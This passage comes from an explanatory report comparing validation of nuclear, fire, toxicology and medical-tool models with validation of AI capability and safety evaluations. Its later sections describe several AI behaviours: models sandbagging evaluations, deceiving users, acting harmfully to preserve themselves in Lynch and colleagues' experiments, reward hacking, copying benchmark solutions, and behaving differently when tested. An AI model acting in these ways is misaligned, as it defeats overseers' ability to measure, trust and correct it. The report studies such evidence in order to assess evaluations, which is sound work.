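Once the developer has estimated the uncertainties, the analyst has to carry them through to the plant calculation. A common method is to give each uncertain input a probability distribution, then run the program repeatedly, drawing a new random value for every input each time. The reactor's power, the decay heat and the strength of the cooling would all differ slightly from run to run.

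The aim is to find a temperature that at least 95 percent of all possible runs would stay below. The lowest such temperature is the 95th percentile. Each random run has a 95 percent chance of falling below it, so the chance that all of n independent runs do so is 0.95 to the power n. For 59 runs:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 1 − 0.0485 = 0.9515

The largest of the 59 results therefore has about a 95 percent chance of exceeding the true 95th percentile. With 58 runs the chance is 94.9 percent, so 59 is the minimum. Engineers call this a 95/95 result and usually credit the method to the statistician Samuel Wilks. If the hottest of the 59 runs reaches 2,050 °F, the analyst can say with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of possible runs would stay at or below that temperature.

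The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs or the shape of the distribution of results, which is a great advantage when each run takes hours. However, the highest of 59 results varies a good deal from one set of runs to the next. Taking the second highest of 93 results gives a steadier answer with the same confidence.

The 95 percent confidence level applies to one set of runs chosen in advance. An analyst who runs two sets and reports the lower maximum has only about a 91 percent chance of exceeding the true percentile, because both maxima must exceed it. With five sets, the chance drops to 78 percent. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many sets the analyst ran. The calculation also covers only one output, while section 50.46 has numerical limits for temperature, oxidation and hydrogen. Covering all three together with the same confidence takes 124 runs.

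A more serious limitation is that the percentile describes the program's results, not the reactor's behaviour. Suppose an analyst applies the method to the basketball model and varies g between 8.6 and 8.8, the range that fitted the low drops. All 59 predictions for a fall from 100 metres would be between 4.77 and 4.82 seconds, but the ball would take 6.21 seconds. More runs would make the estimate of the percentile more precise without reducing this error.

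The NRC's method reduces this problem by treating some of the model's errors as uncertain inputs. If separate tests show that a formula for heat transfer is typically wrong by 20 percent, the analyst varies it by a corresponding amount. The developer must also allow for scaling and for the way the program divides the plant into cells. The analyst cannot assign a statistical distribution to errors that nobody has thought of or that no test has revealed, so the claim of 95 percent is only as reliable as the ranking and experiments that came before it.

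### A bias and a spread for each quantity

Nuclear plants also need predictions of fire, since a burning cabinet or cable tray could disable safety equipment. Fire experiments are easier because researchers can set fire to a full-size room. In NUREG-1824, the NRC (2006) and the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, compared fire models with experiments. They followed a published standard for evaluating fire models and included a library of typical plant fires so that analysts could see which models suit which fires.

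NUREG-1824 and its later supplement give two numbers for each quantity a model predicts. The bias is the typical ratio of prediction to measurement, and the spread is how much individual results scatter around it. For a prediction M with bias b and relative spread s, the best estimate of the real value is M/b, with a standard deviation of s × M/b.

Suppose a model overpredicts the temperature rise of cables by 10 percent on average (a bias of 1.10), with a spread of 20 percent. These figures are only for illustration. The model predicts that a fire will heat a cable by 275 °C, and the cable fails if it heats up by 300 °C. The uncorrected prediction implies that the cable survives. Correcting for the bias gives an estimated rise of 250 °C with a standard deviation of 50 °C, so the failure point is one standard deviation above the estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance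 of failure is about 16 percent.

This is more informative than the pass marks in the LNG protocol, because the decision-maker can see what the model's error means for the case at hand. PHMSA applies the same factor of two to Phast whether the program tends to overpredict, as it did in the Coyote trials, or underpredicts badly, as it did in Burro 8. But a bias is an average over a set of experiments, so it can hide differences between them, as the grouped LNG scores did. The two numbers are reliable only for fires similar to those tested.

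### Why extrapolation is defensible here

Reactor analysts extrapolate further than users of Phast do, from test loops to a much larger plant and an accident that nobody has staged. They have good reasons to expect their errors to stay within bounds. The best is that their programs are built on equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which hold in a plant just as they do in a test loop.

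These equations contain more unknowns than they can determine, so developers add closure relationships, which are formulas for things like friction and heat transfer. Many are fitted to experimental data and hold only over a limited range. The NRC gives the example of Newton's law of cooling, which fails where a hot surface loses much of its heat by radiation, even though the energy equation remains correct. Physical law therefore justifies only part of the extrapolation. The rest depends on testing every closure relationship over the conditions of the accident, and Appendix K requires programs to check that certain boiling formulas stay within the range their authors specified. Engineers can then use the ratios from the scaling analysis to measure how far the plant lies from the tests.

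Test data also stay relevant only if the equipment stays much the same. The physics of boiling water has not changed since 1971, and a plant's pipes and pumps change slowly and with records, so an experiment can remain useful for decades. Whether AI systems have comparable laws or stability is a separate dispute.

Cladding also changes over years in a reactor, and research after 1974 found ways for it to become brittle that the original limits did not account for. Even a perfect temperature calculation would not show that the cladding would survive if it could fail within the temperature and oxidation limits. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits to address these findings. The proposal never became part of section 50.46, which the agency last amended in 2007, and in 2025 the NRC denied a petition by Ralph Meyer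 to change the section.

### New fuels and new rules

The NRC is revising much of its rulebook. In July 2026 it published *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 553-page proposal that would amend Part 50, which contains section 50.46 and Appendix K. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal includes risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements, and the commissioners could review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

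The NRC says the changes would allow higher-enriched and accident-tolerant fuels and focus safety requirements on "credible, risk-significant scenarios". New fuels weaken the argument based on stable equipment. Section 50.46 names only two kinds of cladding, zircaloy and ZIRLO. A different metal may swell, oxidize or break differently, so developers would need new separate-effects tests before relying on the existing test record.

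If analysts may focus on credible accidents and give less attention to the largest pipe break because it is so unlikely, their estimate of its probability also needs validating, and there are few failures of large pipes to check it against. In 2009 the NRC proposed a voluntary, risk-informed alternative to the present loss-of-coolant analysis, but section 50.46 still has only the two routes.

FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that another new NRC rule lets applicants reuse analyses and test results from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. Applicants still have to show how the results apply to NRC requirements, and the NRC says it will review each application independently. Some commenters worried that classified data would escape civilian scrutiny. The review also depends on people who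 can recognize a scaling distortion or two errors that cancel out, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had been losing its most experienced staff.

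## Qualifying a test method for a stated use

Regulators also qualify laboratory tests and measuring tools, which resemble AI evaluations more closely than a dispersion program does. A toxicity test exposes cells or animals to a chemical, and toxicologists use the response as a guide to the chemical's effects on people. Neither a toxicity test nor an AI evaluation has equations comparable to the conservation of mass that link its results to the outcome, so developers have to establish the link with evidence.

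### How toxicologists validate a test

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 countries, publishes guidelines for testing chemicals. Its *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), usually called Guidance Document 34, explains how a new test can become one of these guidelines. Toxicologists use "validation" more broadly than dispersion modellers do, to mean establishing that a test is both reliable and relevant for a specific purpose. A test is reliable if it gives the same result when the same laboratory or a different one repeats it, and relevant if it correctly measures or predicts the effect of interest.

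The developer first states what regulators would use the test for and how what it measures relates to the harm. The intended use affects how much evidence the test needs. A screening test, which helps an agency decide which chemicals to examine first, can leave the final judgement to later tests, but a test that replaces an animal study has to perform at least as well as that study. The developer then writes a detailed protocol, including the rule for classifying a reading as positive or negative.

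Several laboratories, often three or four, use this protocol to test the same reference chemicals, whose effects toxicologists already know and which range from strongly harmful to harmless. The organizers replace the chemicals' names with codes so that the staff cannot adjust their readings to the expected answer. Because the codes also hide which substances are dangerous, the guidance suggests giving each laboratory sealed envelopes with the health information for each chemical. The staff may open an envelope only in an emergency, and at the end of the study they return all the envelopes and explain in writing why they opened any.

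Analysts then calculate how often the laboratories agreed and how often the test was right. The test's sensitivity is the share of harmful chemicals it detects, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it identifies as harmless. Analysts also define its applicability domain, the types of chemical and the range of responses for which it works reliably. For example, a test may be good at identifying active substances but unable to show that a substance is inactive.

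The guidance lets the study's managers change the decision rule after seeing the results if they document the change and justify it scientifically. This is sensible when the results show that a threshold was badly placed, but the new rule will fit the tested chemicals partly because it was adjusted using their results. Its accuracy should therefore be checked on chemicals that weren't used to adjust it, as with the calibrated basketball model.

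Seventeen US federal agencies belong to the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM). ICCVAM's *Validation, Qualification, and Regulatory Acceptance of New Approach Methodologies* (2024) keeps the OECD's principles but criticizes the usual process as long and expensive. Like the National Research Council, the committee rejects the idea that a method becomes universally "validated" by passing one study across several laboratories. It wants developers to agree on the context of use with the agency before designing the study, because agencies work under different laws and one may refuse a method that another accepts.

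ICCVAM also prefers tests whose biological basis is understood. If a test merely correlates with the harm, it may be usable only for chemicals similar to those in the validation study, because nobody knows why the correlation holds or when it would fail. The OECD is revising Guidance Document 34. According to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, the revision will include clearer criteria for deciding when a method is ready for validation.

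### Three tests for skin allergy

Some chemicals sensitise the skin, which means one exposure primes the immune system and later contact causes an allergic rash. In the standard animal test, the local lymph node assay, experimenters put the chemical on the ears of mice and measure how fast cells multiply in the nearby lymph nodes. A threefold increase over untreated mice counts as positive.

OECD Guideline 497, adopted in 2021, allows combinations of non-animal tests to replace the animal test. The simplest combination, called "2 out of 3", uses tests for successive steps in how a skin allergy develops. *Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation* (Casati, Asturiol and colleagues, 2022) gives the thresholds below.

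| Test | What it measures | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| DPRA | How much of two synthetic protein fragments reacts with the chemical | More than 6.38% on average |
| KeratinoSens | Light from modified skin cells when a protective response switches on | More than 1.5 times the control |
| h-CLAT | Two surface markers on a line of human immune cells | More than 1.5 times the control for one marker, or twice for the other |

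The laboratory can start with any two of the three tests. If they agree, their shared result is the prediction. If they disagree, the laboratory runs the third test and uses its result. The rule is fixed, so two laboratories with the same readings must reach the same conclusion.

A reading just above a threshold is weaker evidence than one far above it. The OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) describes how experts used the variation in earlier validation studies to calculate a borderline range for each test. The DPRA's range is 4.95 to 8.32 percent. The combination gives a conclusive answer only if at least two tests with readings outside their borderline ranges agree. Under this rule, 34 of the 168 reference chemicals have no conclusive result.

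The experts also considered a more cautious version, in which borderline positive readings count as positive and only borderline negative ones count as uncertain. They chose the less cautious version as the default but left this one available for some regulatory uses. It could suit an agency that worries more about missing an allergen than about restricting a harmless product.

The table below compares the combination with the mouse test, and both with results from people. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is more informative than the share of correct answers because 135 of the 168 chemicals sensitise mice, so a test that classified every chemical as a sensitiser would be right 80 percent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50 percent.

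| Method | Reference | Chemicals | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 3, conclusive results | Mice | 134 | 82% | 85% | 84% |
| 2 out of 3, all results | Mice | 168 | 74% | 85% | 79% |
| 2 out of 3, conclusive results | People | 55 | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| 2 out of 3, all results | People | 65 | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Mouse test | People | 56 | 94% | 22% | 58% |

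Leaving out the inconclusive results raises the sensitivity against mouse data from 74 to 82 percent. The higher figure is fair to report as long as users remember that it covers only about four-fifths of the chemicals. A regulator needs other evidence for the rest.

The guideline's other two original combinations add a computer prediction to the DPRA and h-CLAT, and can also separate strong sensitisers from weaker ones. Against human data, they detected 93 and 94 percent of sensitisers but correctly identified only 44 percent of harmless chemicals. "2 out of 3" has higher balanced accuracy, but a regulator who mainly wants to avoid missing an allergen might prefer the other two.

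The approval covers only the named tests. The developer of a similar test has to show that it works in the combination before anyone can substitute it. According to Casati and colleagues, mixtures were also outside the applicability domain in 2022, though work to include substances with several constituents had begun.

### When the reference test is wrong

The mouse test detected nearly all the human sensitisers but wrongly flagged most of the harmless chemicals. The published percentages correspond to the following counts:

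| | Positive in mice | Negative in mice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitises people | 44 | 3 |
| Does not sensitise people | 7 | 2 |

A test that was always right about people would have a balanced accuracy of 63 percent if it were judged against the mouse test. It would detect 44 of the 51 chemicals classed as sensitisers in mice (86 percent) and clear 2 of the 5 classed as harmless (40 percent). A test that reproduced every mouse test result, including the errors, would score 100 percent. If regulators had compared new methods only with the mouse test, they would have favoured methods that shared its errors.

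Careless or inconsistent testing does not explain these errors. When the expert group applied strict quality criteria to the mouse studies, repeated studies of the same chemical usually gave the same classification, though few chemicals had enough repeats to be sure. The mouse test can therefore be reliable without being relevant for these chemicals, and repeating it in ten laboratories would not have revealed the problem.

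A dispute about fat-soluble chemicals helped reveal the problem. The cell tests seemed to miss many fat-soluble chemicals that sensitised mice, and Danish experts suggested that these chemicals dissolved too poorly to reach the cells. But most of the missed chemicals had damaged or killed cells, so they must have reached them. A comparison with human data then showed that most of the mouse test's false positives were fat-soluble chemicals, so at least some of the cell tests' apparent misses were probably correct results. *Reduced specificity for the local lymph node assay for lipophilic chemicals* treats this as a problem for validating new methods, since the mouse test is still the regulatory standard among animal tests.

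Human data are a better reference, but they are scarce. The expert group collected 2,277 patch test results published from the late 1950s to 2019. In these tests, researchers put a chemical on volunteers' skin. About 73 percent of the usable results could not show whether a chemical was a sensitiser under the international classification system, mostly because the researchers had tried only one dose. The group classified 66 chemicals, of which only 11 were not sensitisers. Many of the tests were on fragrance ingredients, which are not very representative of the range of chemicals a regulator has to assess.

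The specificity figures are very uncertain because so few harmless chemicals were tested. The mouse test's 22 percent is 2 out of 9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 60 percent. The "2 out of 3" method's 88 percent is 7 out of 8, with an interval of about 47 to nearly 100 percent. The evidence favours the new method but is too limited to establish how large its advantage is. The decision to accept it still seems right, because its sensitivity is similar to the mouse test's and there is little sign that the mouse test is better at correctly identifying harmless chemicals.

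Random error in the reference also limits the score a new method can achieve. If an animal test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, even a perfect new method would agree with a single run only 90 percent of the time. Two runs of the animal test on the same chemical would agree only 82 percent of the time if their errors are independent. ICCVAM therefore recommends measuring how much the animal results vary before deciding how closely a new method should match them. AI evaluators often have a more basic problem, because some of the most serious risks have no accepted reference measure.

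### Tools for developing drugs

Drug companies use measurements to decide whom to include in a trial and whether a medicine works. The FDA can qualify such a measurement, or the method for making it, as a drug development tool. Any company may then use the tool for the stated purpose without having to persuade the agency of its value again. The agency has a similar voluntary programme for tools that test medical devices, according to the US National Toxicology Program's web page *Policies and Guidance for Implementation of Alternative Methods*.

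A drug development tool's context of use is a description of what the tool measures, in which patients and for what decision. For example, a blood test that identifies suitable trial participants might be useless for showing whether they have improved.

Under ASME V&V 40, the 2018 American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard behind the FDA's 2023 guidance on simulations, the evidence for a model should become more rigorous as the model risk rises. Model risk depends on model influence, which is how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong.

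Suppose a company simulates the stresses in a hip implant. If it also breaks many real implants in a testing machine, the simulation has little influence on the decision, and modest validation may be enough. The same simulation needs much stronger evidence if it replaces those tests. By this reasoning, a dispersion program for an LNG plant needs strong evidence, since both its influence and the possible harm are high.

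People still have to judge whether influence is low or medium and how much error they can accept, because the standard does not set a pass mark for each level of risk. The applicant has a reason to choose the lower grade. The standard is useful mainly because it requires the applicant to write these judgements down, so that the regulator can dispute them before the results are in.

The 2023 guidance does not cover most AI. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft for AI models that support decisions about drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. It uses the same idea of risk and sets out seven steps. The company defines the question and the context of use, assesses the model's risk, writes a plan to show that the model is credible, and carries it out. It then documents the results, including any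 departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for the use. The draft does not cover AI that companies use to discover drugs or run their internal operations.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model is used to predict which trial participants have a low enough risk to go home after a dose. If the decision is based only on the model, its influence is high, and a wrong prediction could send home someone who needs emergency treatment. In another example, a manufacturer uses a model to check how much liquid is in vials of medicine. The manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before releasing the batch, so the model has less influence.

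Instead of abandoning a model that falls short, a company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, collect more data, put controls on the model's use, or change how it built the model. The FDA therefore has more choices than PHMSA had with Phast, where the main remedy was a safety factor.

### An AI tool that reads liver biopsies

Regulators have qualified AIM-NASH, an AI tool from the American company PathAI. It scores biopsies from people with MASH, formerly called NASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. In trials of new treatments, pathologists examine slices of liver and score the fat, the inflammation, the swelling of damaged cells and the scarring. They often disagree on the scores, which makes it harder to tell whether a drug has worked.

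PathAI trained AIM-NASH on more than 100,000 annotations that 59 pathologists had made on over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. In March 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued its first qualification opinion for an AI tool, accepting the use of AIM-NASH in MASH trials. Trials usually rely on a consensus of three pathologists. The EMA concluded that AIM-NASH readings verified by one expert pathologist varied less than that consensus. In December 2025 AIM-NASH became the first AI drug development tool that the FDA had qualified.

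In the main validation study, *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool for scoring of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis*, Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues (2025) compared pathologists working with and without the tool. The assisted pathologists were more accurate on inflammation and cell swelling. They were not shown to be better on fat and scarring, but they met the study's test for being no worse.

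The comparison has the same weakness as one with the mouse test, because the reference is itself based on expert judgement. A program that always gives the same score to the same image will reduce variation even if the score is wrong. Pulaski and her co-workers measured accuracy as well as consistency, but they judged accuracy by how close the scores were to expert pathologists' conclusions. Only long-term data on patients can show whether a better score means that a patient is less likely to develop liver failure. This limitation is probably acceptable for the stated use, since trials already depended on pathologists' scores and the tool only had to improve on the existing way of producing them.

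Both agencies require a pathologist to check the result. Under the FDA's qualification, the pathologist must review the image as well as the tool's scores, may reject the scores, and remains responsible for the final reading. In V&V 40's terms, this lowers the tool's influence, but only if pathologists notice its errors and are willing to overrule it. The validation study provides some reassurance because it tested pathologists using the tool as they would in trials. It is weaker evidence about pathologists who have accepted the tool's scores for months and stopped looking closely.

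The EMA's opinion covers a locked version of the model, which PathAI cannot change while relying on the qualification. The agency encourages improvements but warns that it may need to qualify the tool again after major changes. PathAI therefore has to choose between keeping the approved version and improving it, as DNV did with Phast.

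## What an AI evaluation predicts, and how far it has been checked

PathAI's tool does one job, and both of its qualifications describe that job precisely. A general-purpose AI model can write software, discuss a medical problem and operate a computer, and people draw many different conclusions from its test scores. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons for testing such a model, including measuring what it can do, identifying risks, giving assurance that it is safe and predicting whether later models could cause a catastrophe. Each of these involves a separate prediction, which can be wrong in its own way.

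### Five claims and what would disprove them

| Claim | Example | Outcome that would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do something | It can fix bugs in working software | It fails at ordinary jobs like the ones it passed in the test |
| The system cannot do something | It cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen | Someone gets that guidance from it |
| The system will not do something | It will not deceive its users | It deceives a user in normal use |
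| The safeguards hold | Its filters block requests for help with cyberattacks | An attacker gets the help with no more time, skill or money than the claim allows for |
| A future system will stay below a threshold | The next model will not be able to copy itself to other computers | The next model can do it |

A single genuine success shows that a system can do something, but it takes many attempts to learn how reliably. Failure is harder to interpret. If a system never produces a working cyberattack in a week of testing, the tester knows only that one set of prompts, tools and spending limits was not enough. Carro and colleagues' framework therefore has evaluators record the exact version of the system and the test conditions, such as settings, tools and available computation. These details help define a context of use. They matter most for a claim that a system cannot do something, because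 a user with better tools might succeed where the tester failed.

A claim that an AI system will not do something is a claim about how often it does it. Suppose testers hold 1,000 conversations with a system and it never deceives them. A system that deceives people in 0.3 percent of conversations would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing this result, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Over a million conversations, the same rate would produce about 3,000 deceptions. The calculation holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the system behaves the same way when someone is testing it.

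Testers often measure safeguards by attacking them and reporting the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a forbidden answer. Even at a rate of 1 percent, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Comparing the rates of two systems is also difficult. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that applying the same procedure to both is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For example, attacks developed against one model may fail on another only because nobody adapted them.

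Evaluators cannot test a future system yet, so they infer its abilities from those of existing models. This prediction can be wrong even if every measurement of the existing models was accurate.

### The reasoning that links a test to a claim

For an AI evaluation, the counterpart of the LNG protocol's scientific assessment would be to examine the argument that leads from the test tasks to the claim. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the assumptions in that argument with regulation in mind.

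Evaluators seldom test a dangerous act directly. They use a proxy task, a safer task that stands in for it, such as breaking into a practice network instead of a real one. Concluding that an existing system is safe because it failed the proxy tasks depends on three assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered every route by which the system could cause serious harm.
- A system that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one.
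- The evaluators drew out the system's full abilities, which researchers call elicitation.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify all three for misuse, where the danger is a person using the system to do harm. Evaluators then only have to match what malicious people could think of and do. They can also gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, while the public gets monitored access to the finished product. That advantage would disappear if someone stole the model and could retrain it.

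The assumptions are much harder to justify for a system that causes harm on its own initiative. It might find a way to cause harm that no person had considered, or one that doesn't require the skills in the proxy task. It might also deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way at present to show that evaluators have found the limit of such a system's abilities.

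Forecasting a future model's capabilities requires seven assumptions. Evaluators look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop or add precautions when they find these precursors.

| Assumption about future models | Can evaluators justify it, according to Barnett and Thiergart? |
|---|---|
| They have considered every route to harm open to the next models | Not yet for misuse, and not feasibly for autonomous systems |
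| The proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| The dangerous capability cannot appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| They have fully elicited the precursor capabilities | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| The precursors appear early enough for evaluators to catch them | No, because nobody can predict the size of the gap |
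| They are tracking everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Their forecasts are accurate | Not without a track record, which did not exist in 2024 |

A model can gain both the precursor and the dangerous capability between one evaluation and the next, just as a narrow gas cloud can pass undetected between two sensors. The evaluators then get no warning, however good their tests are.

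In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) frame the same argument in terms of validity, psychologists' term for how well the evidence supports an interpretation of a test score. They distinguish five main types of validity and illustrate them with the example of someone who concludes that a model can reason because it solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

Content validity is how fully the test covers what the claim includes. Stanford HAI points out that human-expert mathematical reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems don't fully cover. Construct validity is how well the test measures the property it is meant to measure. Scores should agree with other measures of reasoning and not simply reflect something else, such as memorization of published solutions. External validity is whether the result holds in other settings,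 and consequential validity concerns the effects of using the test.

Criterion validity is the degree to which an evaluation's results agree with an accepted independent measure of the outcome. Of the five kinds of validity, it is the closest to validating a dispersion model against gas readings. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of checking whether olympiad scores predict results on tests of common-sense reasoning. That check is weaker than a comparison with gas readings, because the second test also needs validating. DNV had the same difficulty when it checked parts of Phast against another program.

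*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 questions from public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) by the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously, so scores on those benchmarks do not provide direct evidence of whether a model has these abilities.

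Evaluators can also be vague about what they are measuring. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a test without first defining the concept precisely. One team measuring "deception" might count any false statement, while another counts only false statements that serve a goal. Their scores would differ even if both tests worked perfectly.

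Jo and Wilson (2026) explain in *Position* that even an average score depends on a theory. Averaging assumes that every question is equally informative and that errors are random, so they cancel out over many questions. AI systems break the second assumption because rewording a question, changing a setting or adding context can shift their results systematically. Most benchmarks use only one wording of each question, and asking more questions in the same style would not remove the bias, just as repeating the basketball drops would not have averaged out the air resistance.

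### Faulty tasks and answer keys

Verifying an AI evaluation means checking the tasks as well as the scoring, because a task may be impossible to solve as written. In 2026, audits found serious faults in three prominent benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 59.4% of the 138 were faulty |
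| SWE-Bench Pro (731 public tasks) | An automated filter screened the set, and reviewers examined the 286 tasks it flagged | 200 broken tasks according to AI agents supervised by a researcher, 249 according to software engineers |
| FrontierMath (350 problems) | The full set, first with AI assistance and then by people | Errors in 42% |

SWE-bench Verified consists of bug reports from open-source Python projects. The AI system gets the report and the old code, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that found problems the reviewers had missed. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One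 test imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the bug report, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the bug report left out, and 5.1 percent had other problems.

The auditors chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. But the best score by then was 80.9 percent, so faulty tasks could account for most of the remaining failures.

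Faulty tests make a model look less capable than it is, but memorized answers have the opposite effect. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks, which means the models had seen this material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description did not specify, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes.

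In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation that July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A model that failed every broken task could have scored at most 66 to 73 percent, depending on which reviewers were right, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

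FrontierMath contains original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026 its operator, the research organization Epoch AI, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total rose after human checks, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 12 update addressed errors in 42 percent of problems and left 338 problems in the set. The website systems-analysis.ru counts 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. The faulty version therefore ranked models fairly well but understated how many of these problems they could solve.

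These errors matter because a safety threshold usually depends on what a model can do, not on how it ranks against other models. The dangerous errors reject correct solutions, which can make a model seem to fall short of a threshold it has passed. OpenAI uses measurements of coding ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its safety decisions. The wrong fence layout in the LNG database was a comparable fault, but it affected only a small group of tests.

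Scoring is harder when an answer has no fixed form. Caban, a researcher at the software company Red Hat, describes a comparison of automated markers with two people. The comparison measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two markers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two people reached 0.835 with each other. A single AI judge reached 0.567, a panel of three reached 0.432, and a program that looked for expected strings of text reached 0.049. Of the 55 papers on AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no such statistic. He picked the papers to cover the main types of failure, so the share may differ across the whole field. He also cites a review that found flawed tasks in 7 of 10 benchmarks for agents, including one where an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline-booking tasks.

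### Looking for outcomes to compare with

When the outcome is harmless, researchers can validate an evaluation directly, as they do a dispersion model. Many tests of customer-service agents use a second AI model to play the customer. Seshadri and colleagues, whose work Caban summarizes, repeated such a test with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers made agents look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. Swapping one simulated customer for another changed the agents' success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

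Nobody has comparable measurements for loss of control, in which a developer can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews the quality of the experiments on this risk. The review selected 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 pairs of study and property to assess.

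Three of the researchers independently scored each combination for construct, content and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided each score. One "insufficient" score made the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, mostly "proceed with caution" scores made the property "weakly plausible", and mostly "reasonable" scores made it "highly plausible". If the study had found evidence against the property, these ratings became "weakly implausible" and "highly implausible". The team then combined the ratings for each property and worked out how much they might change with stricter or more lenient scoring.

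| Property | Strict scoring | Actual result | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself elsewhere) | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (keeping an unintended goal that worked in training) | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
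| Persuasion | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores it) | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when people are testing it) | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
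| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and does not mean the risk is unlikely. Only one study, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), received a reasonable score for content validity, and none did for external validity. The same study was the only one to receive a "highly" rating, for evidence that models lacked situational awareness.

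Objections to individual studies explain the low scores. Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models in a crisis where harmful action was the only way to protect their goal. The models often acted to preserve themselves, but they may simply have been solving the problem they were given. Some experiments on situational awareness used public test questions, which a model may recognize from its training without being aware of its own situation. Uuk and colleagues called the overall evidence on autonomous replication speculative because one study found evidence that models could do it and another found that they fell short.

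The researchers left out criterion validity because no accepted standard exists for any of these properties. In the terms of the LNG protocol, their review is therefore a scientific assessment of 19 experiments. They judged whether each experiment could support its claim, but had no measured outcomes to compare with the results. They also say they cannot validate their own scoring rules, since that would require knowing how plausible loss of control is.

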